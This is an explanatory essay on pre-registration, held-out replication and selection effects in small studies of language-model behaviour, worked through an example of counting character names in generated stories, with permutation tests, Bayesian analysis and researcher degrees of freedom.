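# Pre-registration and held-out replication in small exploratory studies of AI model behaviour

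## What small studies of model behaviour measure

Pre-registration means writing down a study's hypothesis, method and analysis in a dated, unalterable record before collecting the data. Held-out replication means repeating a measurement on material that played no part in forming the hypothesis. Both are established in medicine and psychology. They matter in AI research because many reports about language models (programs that generate text in reply to a request) begin when someone reads a few hundred outputs, notices a recurring pattern and counts it. The count may reflect a stable tendency of the model or a coincidence in those outputs.

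### How a model produces an output

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, based on everything in its context. The context includes the user prompt, which is the request ("Write a story"), and usually a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer or researcher places before the request. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. It then adds that token to the context and repeats the process until the text ends.

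The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-service assistant with four candidate next steps that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
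|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. If the four rows were possible names for a heroine, the most likely name would appear in 87% of stories at the lowest temperature and 45% at the highest, so we can't say how often a model uses a name without stating the temperature. Early draws also affect later ones. Once a story has named a character Elias, the name is in the context and the model will nearly always keep using it, so twenty mentions of Elias in one story come from roughly one draw.

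At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the top-scoring token every time instead. Even so, identical prompts often give different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differ because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits of a token's score. That order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens nearly tie, the last digits determine which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same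 effect for a prompt that runs once alone and once in a batch.

Some recent models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that the model will ignore, and describes the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which the model accepts only the default value of 1. An error message is safer for research than ignoring the setting, because someone who requests 0.2 and sees no error may report a setting that had no effect.

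The model itself can also change. A checkpoint is one fixed, dated version of a model. Anthropic puts the date in the names of its Claude models, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A shorter name may only point to a checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new checkpoint behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, so two sets of stories made a month apart under one name could come from different models. Providers also shut checkpoints down. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5 series models, and once a model is shut down, outside researchers can no longer use it to repeat a study.

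### What a claim about behaviour says

A model's outputs vary, so one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias shows only that the model can write such a story. Other people could check the claim "the model likes the name Elias" if the researcher specified the rate at which the name appears, the population of prompts that rate applies to, and the model or class of models.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five short requests ("Write a story", "Tell me a story" and three close variants) to four models, 1,000 times each, and found Elias in 26.5% of the 20,000 stories. That figure describes GPT-5.4-Mini, OLMo 7b Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 as they were in April 2026, when a user gave them almost no direction. Hamilton and Mimno mention that they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but the 26.5% comes only from the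 five simple ones, so it should not be expected to hold for a request such as a detective story set in Lagos.

A rate also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result. Elias appears in 26.5% of stories and Mara in 16.7%, but per million words of generated text, Hamilton and Mimno count 5,200 occurrences of Mara and 2,428 of Elias. Both measures are reasonable, so a researcher who saw both results before choosing a measure could report either name as the more common one.

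Small studies tend to generalise to too wide a class of models, because "language models do X" is a more interesting claim than "this checkpoint does X". Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models and found that one, Llama 3.3 70B, gave its characters proper names in only 12% of its stories when it had no special instructions about naming. A study of names in that model alone would have had very few names to count, and would have provided almost no information about the other 19.

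### Four terms

An exploratory finding is a pattern noticed in data that was not collected to test for it. For example, someone might read a chatbot's answers to 50 cooking questions and notice that many suggest adding lemon.

In a confirmatory test, the researcher fixes the hypothesis, the measure and the decision rule before anyone sees the data. The decision rule specifies which results will count for the claim, count against it, or be inconclusive. For example, a researcher who thinks a model often uses the word "lemon" might decide, before generating 100 new answers, that the word must occur in at least 30 of them for her claim to stand, that fewer than 20 will count against it, and that anything in between will be inconclusive.

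Her decision becomes a pre-registration if she posts it, with the questions and the checkpoint's name, on a site such as the Open Science Framework before she generates any outputs. The site adds a time stamp, so others can check the order of events.

For a held-out replication, she repeats the lemon count on answers to 50 cooking questions she had not used before. The held-out data could also be new answers to the old questions, or answers from a different model.

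Pre-registration and held-out replication often overlap in practice, but a study can do one without the other. A researcher may replicate a finding on new outputs without registering a plan, then choose among several ways of counting after seeing the results. Or she may register a plan to recount answers she has already read. The registration is then correctly dated, but the test still uses the data that suggested the idea.

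Exploration is still valuable. In *Preregistering NLP research* (NLP is natural language processing, the computational study of language), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) say that exploratory research supplies hypotheses and needs no pre-registration. They quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote that they could never have formed their own most important hypotheses before looking at the data, and who recommended a pre-registered replication afterwards wherever more data are feasible to collect. Collecting more data is nearly always feasible with language models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, says that running one more experimental configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. She also warns that this makes it easy for a person to rerun a study with small changes until it gives the result they hoped for.

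### p-values and confidence intervals

If a model's true rate for some name is 20%, the name will rarely appear in exactly 20 of 100 stories. The count will usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance alone. Researchers use two statistics to describe this uncertainty.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked three readers to compare pairs of stories, one from an ordinary prompt and one from their method for diversifying names, and to say which had the more natural character names. Leaving ties aside, the readers preferred the new method in 6 of 8 pairs. If the method made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss. Eight tosses can fall in 256 ways, and 74 of those are at least as lopsided as six to two in either direction, so p = 74/256, or 0.29. Many fields call a result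 "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, and this one is far above that. The result doesn't show that the two sets of names are equally natural, because eight comparisons are too few to tell, and 0.29 is not the probability that the method has no effect.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a quantity. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If a name appears in 20 of 100 stories, the interval runs from roughly 13% to 29%. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tried telling models to avoid clichéd names, and measured the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. That chance rose by 0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to +0.026, so the data are compatible with a small rise, no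 change or a slight fall.

Both statistics can be read in the ordinary way only if the researcher chose what to count without looking at the data. If she chose it because it looked large in those same data, the result is inflated. This inflation is called the selection effect.

### Where pre-registration comes from

Medicine adopted pre-registration early. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from July 2005 a group of leading medical journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if it was in a public registry. Registration was needed because a treatment looks better in the journals than it is when trials with disappointing results stay unpublished.

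Psychology took up the idea after 2011, when Simmons and colleagues showed that ordinary, undisclosed choices about data collection and analysis could greatly increase the number of false positives, or apparent effects where none exist. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of a large project to repeat earlier psychology studies. According to Vaccaro's summary, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications found effects about half the original size. By then some journals had begun to offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the research plan before there are any results and the journal commits at that point to publishing the study.

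Language research was slow to adopt pre-registration. For a 2021 article, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, and found four papers that mentioned pre-registration, only two of which shared a pre-registration of their own. They proposed questions for language researchers to answer before starting a study. Five years later, Vaccaro argued for pre-registering experiments in which AI models are the subjects, and wrote a template with fields for the exact checkpoint and the verbatim prompts.

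### A running example

In an invented example, a researcher sends the user prompt "Write a short story" 200 times to one checkpoint of one model at temperature 1, each time in a fresh conversation. For 100 of the stories the system prompt is A, "You are a novelist with a distinctive voice." For the other 100 it is B, "You are a helpful assistant." Every story has two named characters, which gives her 200 characters under each prompt. Two is realistic, since Mozo Quesada and colleagues extracted 88,919 characters from 44,782 stories, or about two per story, though their total includes characters known only by a role, such as "the detective".

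A researcher has a model write stories under two system prompts, A and B, to compare their endings. Partway through reading them, she gets the impression that the same few names recur under A but not under B. By the end, she thinks that prompt A produces its own set of names.

Stated as a claim about a rate, her idea is that for this checkpoint, user prompt and temperature, names from a certain set appear more often under A than under B. She has not yet said which names are in the set, and so far she could only take them from the 200 stories she has just read.

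## Why a name list drawn from the data gives only preliminary evidence

To turn her idea into something she can count, the researcher with the 200 stories makes a name list of the five names most skewed towards prompt A. Each appearance of a listed name in a story counts as a hit. She then counts hits in the same 200 stories and finds 37 under A and 13 under B. In a study of this size, she should expect a gap about as large even if the two prompts had no effect on names.

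### The count when the prompts make no difference

Suppose the model takes its characters' names from a pool of forty, and each name has a 5% chance of appearing in any one story under either prompt. Stories would then contain two of these names on average, which matches her data.

Each name should then appear in about 5 of the 100 stories under A and 5 of the 100 under B, but both counts vary by chance. The standard deviation measures how far a count typically is from its average, and its square is the variance. If a name has probability *p* of appearing in each of *n* stories, the variance of its count is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which here is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75. Variances add when one independent count is subtracted from another, so the difference between A and B has a variance of 9.5 and a standard deviation of √9.5, or 3.08. A difference of three stories in either direction is therefore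 unremarkable for any one name.

The researcher has forty such differences, however, and she keeps the five that lean furthest towards A. In forty independent draws from a bell curve, the five highest lie on average about 2.16, 1.75, 1.51, 1.34 and 1.20 standard deviations above the middle. Their mean is 1.59. The rest is arithmetic:

- Each listed name leads by about 1.59 × 3.08 = 4.9 hits.
- The five together lead by about 5 × 4.9 = 24.5 hits.
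- Five names with about 10 appearances each make 50 hits in all.
- The list therefore scores (50 + 24.5) / 2, or about 37, under A, and (50 − 24.5) / 2, or about 13, under B.

The bell curve is only an approximation for counts this small. The exact binomial probabilities give about 39 hits against 15, because a name with a large lead has usually also appeared more often than average overall. The gap is still 24 or 25 hits.

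A test that ignores how the names were selected would treat her 50 hits as 50 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 37 or more heads is 0.00047, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.0009. But if she generated another 100 stories under each prompt and counted the same five names, she should expect about 25 hits under each prompt, because the names' lead in the first batch was due to luck.

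By symmetry, the original 200 stories also contain five names that are more common under B, with about 13 hits under A and 37 under B. She could have reported either list, or both, each with a p-value below 0.001, even though neither prompt has any effect.

### What the selection distorts

The p-value of 0.0009 is the probability of getting such a lopsided count by chance for five names chosen before anyone saw the data. If the five names are instead picked because they are the most lopsided of forty, a gap this large is more likely than not to arise by chance, as the next part shows.

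Selection also inflates the apparent effect, even when there is a real one. Suppose the prompts do shift names, and the real differences vary from name to name about as much as the chance ones, with a standard deviation of 3.1 hits per 100 stories. The observed differences then have a variance of 19, twice the 9.5 that chance alone would produce. The top five names lead by about 35 hits in the original stories, but only half of that lead is real, so the gap in new stories would be about 17. A researcher who planned a replication around a lead of 35 would generate too few stories.

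Something similar may have happened to Nosek, Spies and Motyl, whose case Gelman and Loken (2013) retell in *The garden of forking paths*. They found a large, statistically significant relationship between perceptual judgment and political attitudes. Before publishing, they gathered a new sample large enough to give them more than a 99% chance of reproducing the result if their first estimate of the effect was right. The replication found no significant relationship (p = 0.59).

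The third problem is that the finding may not generalise. All her stories come from one user prompt, one pair of system prompts and one checkpoint, and she noticed the names because they stood out there. If the gap varies from prompt to prompt, a prompt where someone notices the gap probably has a larger one than most. Vaccaro raises the same concern about registered studies, where a researcher may have chosen the prompt during piloting because it produced the expected pattern.

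More stories help with some of this, depending on how she uses them. The table shows what happens when the prompts make no difference and she enlarges the original study but still picks the top five names from it.

| Stories per prompt | Hits under A | Hits under B | Ratio | p-value ignoring selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 13 | 2.8 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 211 | 1.4 | below 0.001 |
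| 10,000 | 2,623 | 2,377 | 1.1 | below 0.001 |

As the number of stories grows, the exaggerated effect shrinks towards nothing, because chance differences grow only with the square root of that number. The p-value doesn't improve, because the five luckiest names out of forty are about 1.6 standard deviations ahead whatever the size of the standard deviation. Gelman and Loken write that multiple comparisons would be a minor problem given large real differences, large samples and little noise. That is right when a real difference exists, since it soon becomes much larger than the difference due to luck, but when none exists, a huge sample gives a tiny difference with a very low p-value.

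Testing the same list, unchanged, on a larger sample of new stories makes the p-value valid and brings the estimated gap close to the true one. With 10,000 new stories per prompt and no real difference, the list would score about 2,500 hits for each prompt, and the two counts would rarely differ by more than 135 by chance.

Neither use of extra stories extends the reach, because even a million of them would still come from one request to one checkpoint.

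### A permutation test that repeats the selection

The original 200 stories can still support a fair test of one claim, that the two prompts lead to different names. She needs to compare her gap of 24 with the gaps that the same way of choosing names would produce by chance. A permutation test makes that comparison by shuffling the labels:

1. Write down the rule that produced the list, such as "the five names with the largest lead under A", and record the gap it gave, 24 hits.
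2. Shuffle the A and B labels at random among the 200 stories, leaving every story's text intact. If the prompts make no difference to names, each shuffled arrangement was as likely as the real one.
3. Apply the rule again to the shuffled data. It will usually pick five different names.
4. Record the gap for the new list.
5. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times, count the shuffles with a gap of at least 24, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

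The result depends on the third step. If she keeps her original five names throughout, the shuffled gaps centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 6.9. Her gap of 24 is then about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and the test gives the same misleading answer as before. If she rebuilds the list in every shuffle, the gaps centre on about 24.5 with a standard deviation of a little over 4. By that approximation, more than half the shuffles would match or exceed her gap, giving a p-value of roughly 0.6. To get below 0.05, she would need a gap of about 33, such as 42 hits against 9. The gap of 35 in the example with real differences would meet that threshold.

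The list is rebuilt for the same reason that Gelman and Loken distrust many published p-values. A p-value describes what would have happened with other data, so it has to account for what the researcher would have done with those data. If the stories had come out differently, she would have listed different names.

The permutation test can only repeat choices that she can write down as a rule. She was reading to compare endings when a run of similar names caught her attention. She might instead have noticed similar opening lines, storms, or names recurring under B. If any of ten unrelated features could have struck her, and she would have tested whichever did, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 when there are no real effects is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Shuffling the names doesn't account for the nine features she never mentions. A low p-value from the test would therefore be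 a good reason to generate new stories, but a weaker basis for a published claim. It would also be evidence about names in general, and wouldn't establish that each of the five belongs on the list, since some may be there by luck.

### Whether the order of hypothesis and data matters

If the researcher had written down her five names a week before she generated the stories, the counts would still be 37 and 13. Philosophers would call that prediction, as opposed to accommodation, which is building a hypothesis to fit data already in hand. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction gives stronger support, and if so, why.

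The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why it can seem to matter whether a claim was made before or after the data were seen. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person forecasts all 100 tosses in advance, and the first 99 forecasts come true. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher explains that 99 correct forecasts are strong evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is no evidence of one. The same reasoning applies to the name list. There are 658,008 ways to choose five names from forty, so if a colleague had handed the researcher those five in a sealed envelope before the first story, she would reasonably suspect that the colleague knew something about the model.

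#### Passing off a discovery as a prediction

In *HARKing* (1998), the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named a common abuse, "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defines it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. The researcher is not HARKing if she draws a list from her stories and says so. She would be if she opened her report with "We predicted that prompt A would favour these five names". Her readers would then have no reason to repeat the selection in a permutation test, and would accept 0.0009 at face value. She could also do this without meaning to, because hindsight can convince people that they expected a result all along, as Lange, Wilcke and colleagues point out in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (2025).

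Kerr suspected that the costs of HARKing exceed its benefits but conceded that the question was open. Rubin distinguishes several practices that go by that name. He considers it never acceptable to construct a hypothesis from the results and present it as if it came before them, but always acceptable to take one word for word from the published literature after seeing the results. Suppose the researcher noticed the recurring names, then found a list that someone else had published from other stories and counted those names in her own stories. That list wouldn't depend on her data, so the arithmetic of the top five wouldn't apply. The same problem could arise, though, if she found six published lists and used the one that fitted best.

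#### Selection without a search

Gelman and Loken wrote their paper largely to answer a common objection to concerns about selection effects, that the researcher ran only one test. They distinguish fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best, from running a single test whose details depend on the data. They think the single test is far more common, and that its dependence on the data is enough to invalidate a p-value.

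Gelman and Loken give the example of a study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test that one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But a pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fit the theory. Each choice seems obvious to someone looking at one dataset, so they don't notice that they are making it.

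The name researcher is in the same position. She read some stories, noticed some names and counted them once, without ever comparing 658,008 lists. She may have made other choices just as naturally, such as counting Elena and Elina as one name because both were common under A. Gelman and Loken also consider the reply that researchers should simply report what they found. They sympathise with it, but say that anyone who does this gives up the p-value, because it is no longer true that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The name researcher may therefore report 37 against 13 as what she saw, but not the p-value of 0.0009.

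#### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that using the same data twice is harmful only when it makes a test too easy to pass. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she says that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Some double uses of data easily meet that standard. In one of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a teacher averages her students' exam scores and concludes that the result is the class average. The teacher's claim comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false.

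Counting can show that these five names appeared more often under A in these 200 stories, but not that this checkpoint uses them more under A, because that claim concerns stories the model has yet to write. Mayo describes a similar case, taken from the statistician Leslie Kish, in which a study compared many infant experiences with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

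Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a rival account and also doubt that Mayo's criterion can separate the good cases from the bad. The name list shows the difficulty. With the five names held fixed, a result this good would occur by luck less than once in a thousand times, so the test looks very severe. But her procedure would practically always find some list leaning towards A, which makes the test look worthless. Mayo replies that neither probability is the relevant one, and that we need to know how often the rule that built the hypothesis would produce a fit as good as the observed one if there were no real difference. The permutation test estimates this at about 0.6. On Mayo's scale, severity is one minus the appropriate error probability, so the list passes with a severity of about 0.4 instead of the 0.999 that the naive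 calculation suggests.

#### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober see the danger as overfitting, which means fitting a hypothesis so closely to the data that it captures chance patterns as well as real ones. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it is used without a safeguard against overfitting. One safeguard is the Akaike score, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracts one point for each adjustable number in the model.

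If a researcher treats her list as given, her model has one adjustable number, the share of the list's hits that fall under A. Setting that share at 37/50 instead of one half raises the log probability by 6.0, with a penalty of one point for the adjustable number. This comparison leaves out the search that produced the list, in which each of forty names could lean either way. A model with a separate lean for each name has about forty extra adjustable numbers. When there is no real difference, each of them raises the log probability by about half a point by fitting noise. The model therefore gains about 20 points but has a penalty of about 40, so it scores about 20 points lower than the model with no leans.

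On this view, the date of a hypothesis helps readers who can't check how the researcher arrived at it. Someone who has all 200 stories and the rule for choosing names can work out the penalty without knowing the date, but for someone who sees only five names and two counts, it matters a great deal whether the researcher fixed the names beforehand.

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2021) identifies one advantage of drawing a hypothesis from existing data. Those data are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. When the researcher generated the 200 stories, she had no stake in any name. Once she has announced a list, she has a stake in it and might be quicker to discard a story that doesn't fit it as defective.

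### The Bayesian reply

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior probability, which is how plausible a hypothesis was before the data, and multiply its odds by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than its rival does. Many of them hold that if both are assessed honestly, it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis or the data came first. The economist John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921, when he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other reasons behind it, and that those reasons, rather than the timing, make it more credible.

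The Bayes factor for the name list compares two hypotheses. The first is that each hit is equally likely to fall under A or B. The second is that A's share could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible. A count of exactly 37 out of 50 has a probability of 0.000315 under the first hypothesis and 1/51 under the second, so the data favour a lean by 62 to 1.

The Bayes factor is the same whether she fixed the five names beforehand or picked them afterwards, which is Mayo's main complaint. Mayo (2025) quotes the Bayesian-minded critics van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who agree that a Bayes factor depends only on how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. Anyone who reported only the Bayes factor of 62 would be as badly misled as by the p-value.

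A Bayesian analysis corrects for the number of possible lists through the prior. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the idea that A favours some set of five names, and has no reason to expect one set over another. That 50% is spread evenly over 658,008 sets, so the odds on her list, against no difference, start at 1 to 658,008. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 62 brings them to about 1 to 10,600. If a good theory of the model had picked out the same list in advance and justified even odds, the same Bayes factor would make it 98% probable. The data also give little support to the broader idea that A favours some set of five names, because most of the other sets show little or no lean.

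A less drastic method is a hierarchical model, which estimates all forty differences together and pulls each one towards the average. The less the differences vary beyond what chance explains, the stronger the pull. If their variance is about 9.5, chance accounts for all of it, and the model shrinks the five leads almost to zero. If it is 19, as in the earlier example with real differences, the model halves the leads, which is correct. Gelman has defended such models at length, and *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (Gelman, 2014) sets his article on why multiple comparisons are usually not a concern beside his later one on forking paths. The two articles are compatible if the analysis includes every comparison. Gelman and Loken insist on that condition and admit that such models are hard to build when there are few comparisons to learn from.

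In practice, it is hard to be honest about the prior. Once the researcher has seen the five names, she can easily think of reasons to have expected them, perhaps that they sound literary and prompt A asks for a novelist. She can no longer tell how much probability she would have given that idea a week earlier, or how many other patterns would have seemed equally natural.

How she chose the names matters much less if she fixes the list and tests it on new stories. If the next 200 stories give 25 hits against 25, the Bayes factor is nearly 6 to 1 in favour of no difference. If they give 37 against 13, as before, the Bayes factor is 62 to 1 in favour of a difference, the p-value of 0.0009 is valid, and she can report both without explaining how she arrived at the list.

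## Recording the exploration and deciding whether to test the finding

Before she fixes the list, the researcher should write down how she arrived at it. The permutation test repeated only one of her choices, the rule for picking names. Before running it, she had also chosen a model, a wording and a temperature, and decided which stories to throw out. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each is defensible, but she could have made it differently after seeing results. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. If she reports only one specification, readers can't judge the result without knowing what else she tried.

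### What to log

A good log has an entry for every request to the model and every analysis, including those she abandoned. For each request, she saves the time, the checkpoint's full name, both prompts word for word, every setting and the raw reply. Vaccaro's catalogue of researcher degrees of freedom includes several that are easy to forget, such as the maximum length of a reply, how many requests run at once, and whether an instruction is in the system prompt or the user prompt. For each analysis, she saves the code and notes which stories she left out and why.

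In summary, her log might look like this:

| Step | What she did | What she decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generated 10 stories with "Write a story" | Too long, so she changed it to "Write a short story" |
| 2 | Generated 20 stories at temperature 0.7 | Endings too alike, so she raised it to 1 |
| 3 | Generated the 200 stories under A and B | Four stopped mid-sentence, so she requested them again |
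| 4 | Counted every mention of each name | Abandoned, because one story used a name 40 times |
| 5 | Counted the stories that contain each name | Kept, with Elena and Elina as one name |
| 6 | Listed the ten names that lean most towards A | Cut the list to five |

The log should also include patterns that she noticed but didn't pursue, such as stories that open with a storm. Without them, nobody can later work out how likely it was that at least one pattern would look significant by chance.

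Retries need particular care. If a name appears in 20% of stories and she gives every story without it one retry, the rate rises to 20% + 80% × 20% = 36%. Regenerating stories that "seem flat" could have a similar effect if the name makes a story seem more vivid to her. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a pre-registered comparison of prompts for writing computer code, prevents this with a one-shot rule that allows no retries. Her own rule is to repeat a request only when the story stops mid-sentence, which is fairly safe because she can apply it without looking at the names.

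A complete log also helps readers check the order of events. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of language models that choose repeatedly from a catalogue of options, comes with its raw replies and a ledger of every call. The researchers made ten pilot calls before the registration, used them only to check that their software could read the replies, and left them out of every analysis. They didn't deposit the registration with an outside registry, so readers can check its time stamps only against the researchers' own ledger. This is weaker evidence than an independent time stamp, although faking it would require making thousands of small details agree.

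### How the choices multiply

The researcher's log contains six choices with two options each: the wording, the temperature, whether to drop or replace unfinished stories, whether to count mentions or stories, whether to merge similar spellings, and whether to list five names or ten. That makes 2⁶ = 64 specifications. If she had also tried three checkpoints, there would be 192. She could cover all 192 with 12 batches of stories (2 wordings × 2 temperatures × 3 checkpoints), analysing each batch in 16 ways. At 1,000 tokens per story and $10 per million tokens, a batch of 200 stories would cost $2 and all 12 would cost $24.

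Twelve batches would give her twelve chances of a lucky result, even if she had fixed the names before starting. If the prompts make no difference and each batch has a 5% chance of giving p below 0.05, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Running 16 analyses on each batch raises that chance further, but by less than 16 separate batches would, because the analyses use the same stories and mostly give the same result. A reader who sees only the best batch will assume the chance was 5%.

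Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how far results can vary across specifications. She looked for anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimate of something else towards it. She varied six things:

- the model (nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families)
- the system prompt (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- how far the anchor was from a plausible answer (three distances)
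- how the prompt presented the anchor (three ways)
- the quantity to estimate (five questions)
- whether to keep or exclude outliers

Together, these give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. She computed an anchoring index for each one, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defended the method each time.

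She could even have made the result look robust by reporting consistent anchoring in three models without mentioning the other six. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine.

We can't tell from the range how much of the variation is error. Models may really differ in how strongly they anchor, and some questions may produce stronger anchoring than others. Five of the six choices alter what the experiment measures, and only the outlier rule leaves the models' answers unchanged. Chance alone would also put some distance between the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The simulation still gives good reason to distrust a general claim that rests on a few specifications, unless the researcher explains how she chose them.

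### When a model does the counting

Many researchers also use a language model to label their data. The name researcher might ask a second model to pick out the characters' names, which would add that model and its prompt to her list of choices. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a study's conclusion.

They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For these they set up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested every hypothesis with human labels, then again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They collected 13 million labels in all. They counted a conclusion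 as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the models, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues add the three rates and halve the total, which gives an overall error rate of 31%. The smallest models had a rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that random labels produced. Prompt style, such as including examples or more detailed instructions, explained very little of the variation in errors, so careful prompting alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

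Those rates apply to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration in good faith. Someone looking for a particular answer can get a false positive much more often. In 94.4% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this happened in 69.7% of cases. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, or 35 with the best models, so there were many chances to find a significant result.

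Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the study counts a wrong conclusion even though the two analyses nearly agree, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. The study also treats the human labels as correct, after dropping texts on which the human labellers disagreed. The models it tested are well behind those of late 2026. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size. Llama's error rate fell from 50% with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 37% with 8 billion, and only to 32% with 70 billion. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to document every combination of model and prompt they try. For the name researcher, checking a sample of the extracted names by hand would be safer still.

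### The argument from cheap experiments

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. They have doubted that pre-registration is worth the trouble when anyone can repeat an experiment. Vaccaro reports that, in an earlier version of the paper, they argued that pre-registration works for traditional experiments, where high costs already discourage people from trying many variants, but that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". That price is realistic, since Horton (2023) ran every experiment in the paper's first version, which he wrote alone, for about $50.

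Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because low costs make a long search easy and the published paper won't show it. She compares this with meta-analysis, the pooling of earlier studies, where reanalysis is also nearly free. Registries for meta-analyses now have wide support because researchers have so much freedom to choose which studies to include.

In their February 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues accept that it is easy to try many prompts and report only the favourable results. They propose that researchers publish all their code and show their results under many versions of the prompt. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 plays characters with different politics and judges whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty new versions, asking it to design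 ten of them to produce different answers. In the rewritten versions, left-leaning characters never rated price rises as fairer than right-leaning ones did. In the translations, "liberal" characters were somewhat more tolerant of price rises than moderates, and Horton and colleagues reported this less tidy result too.

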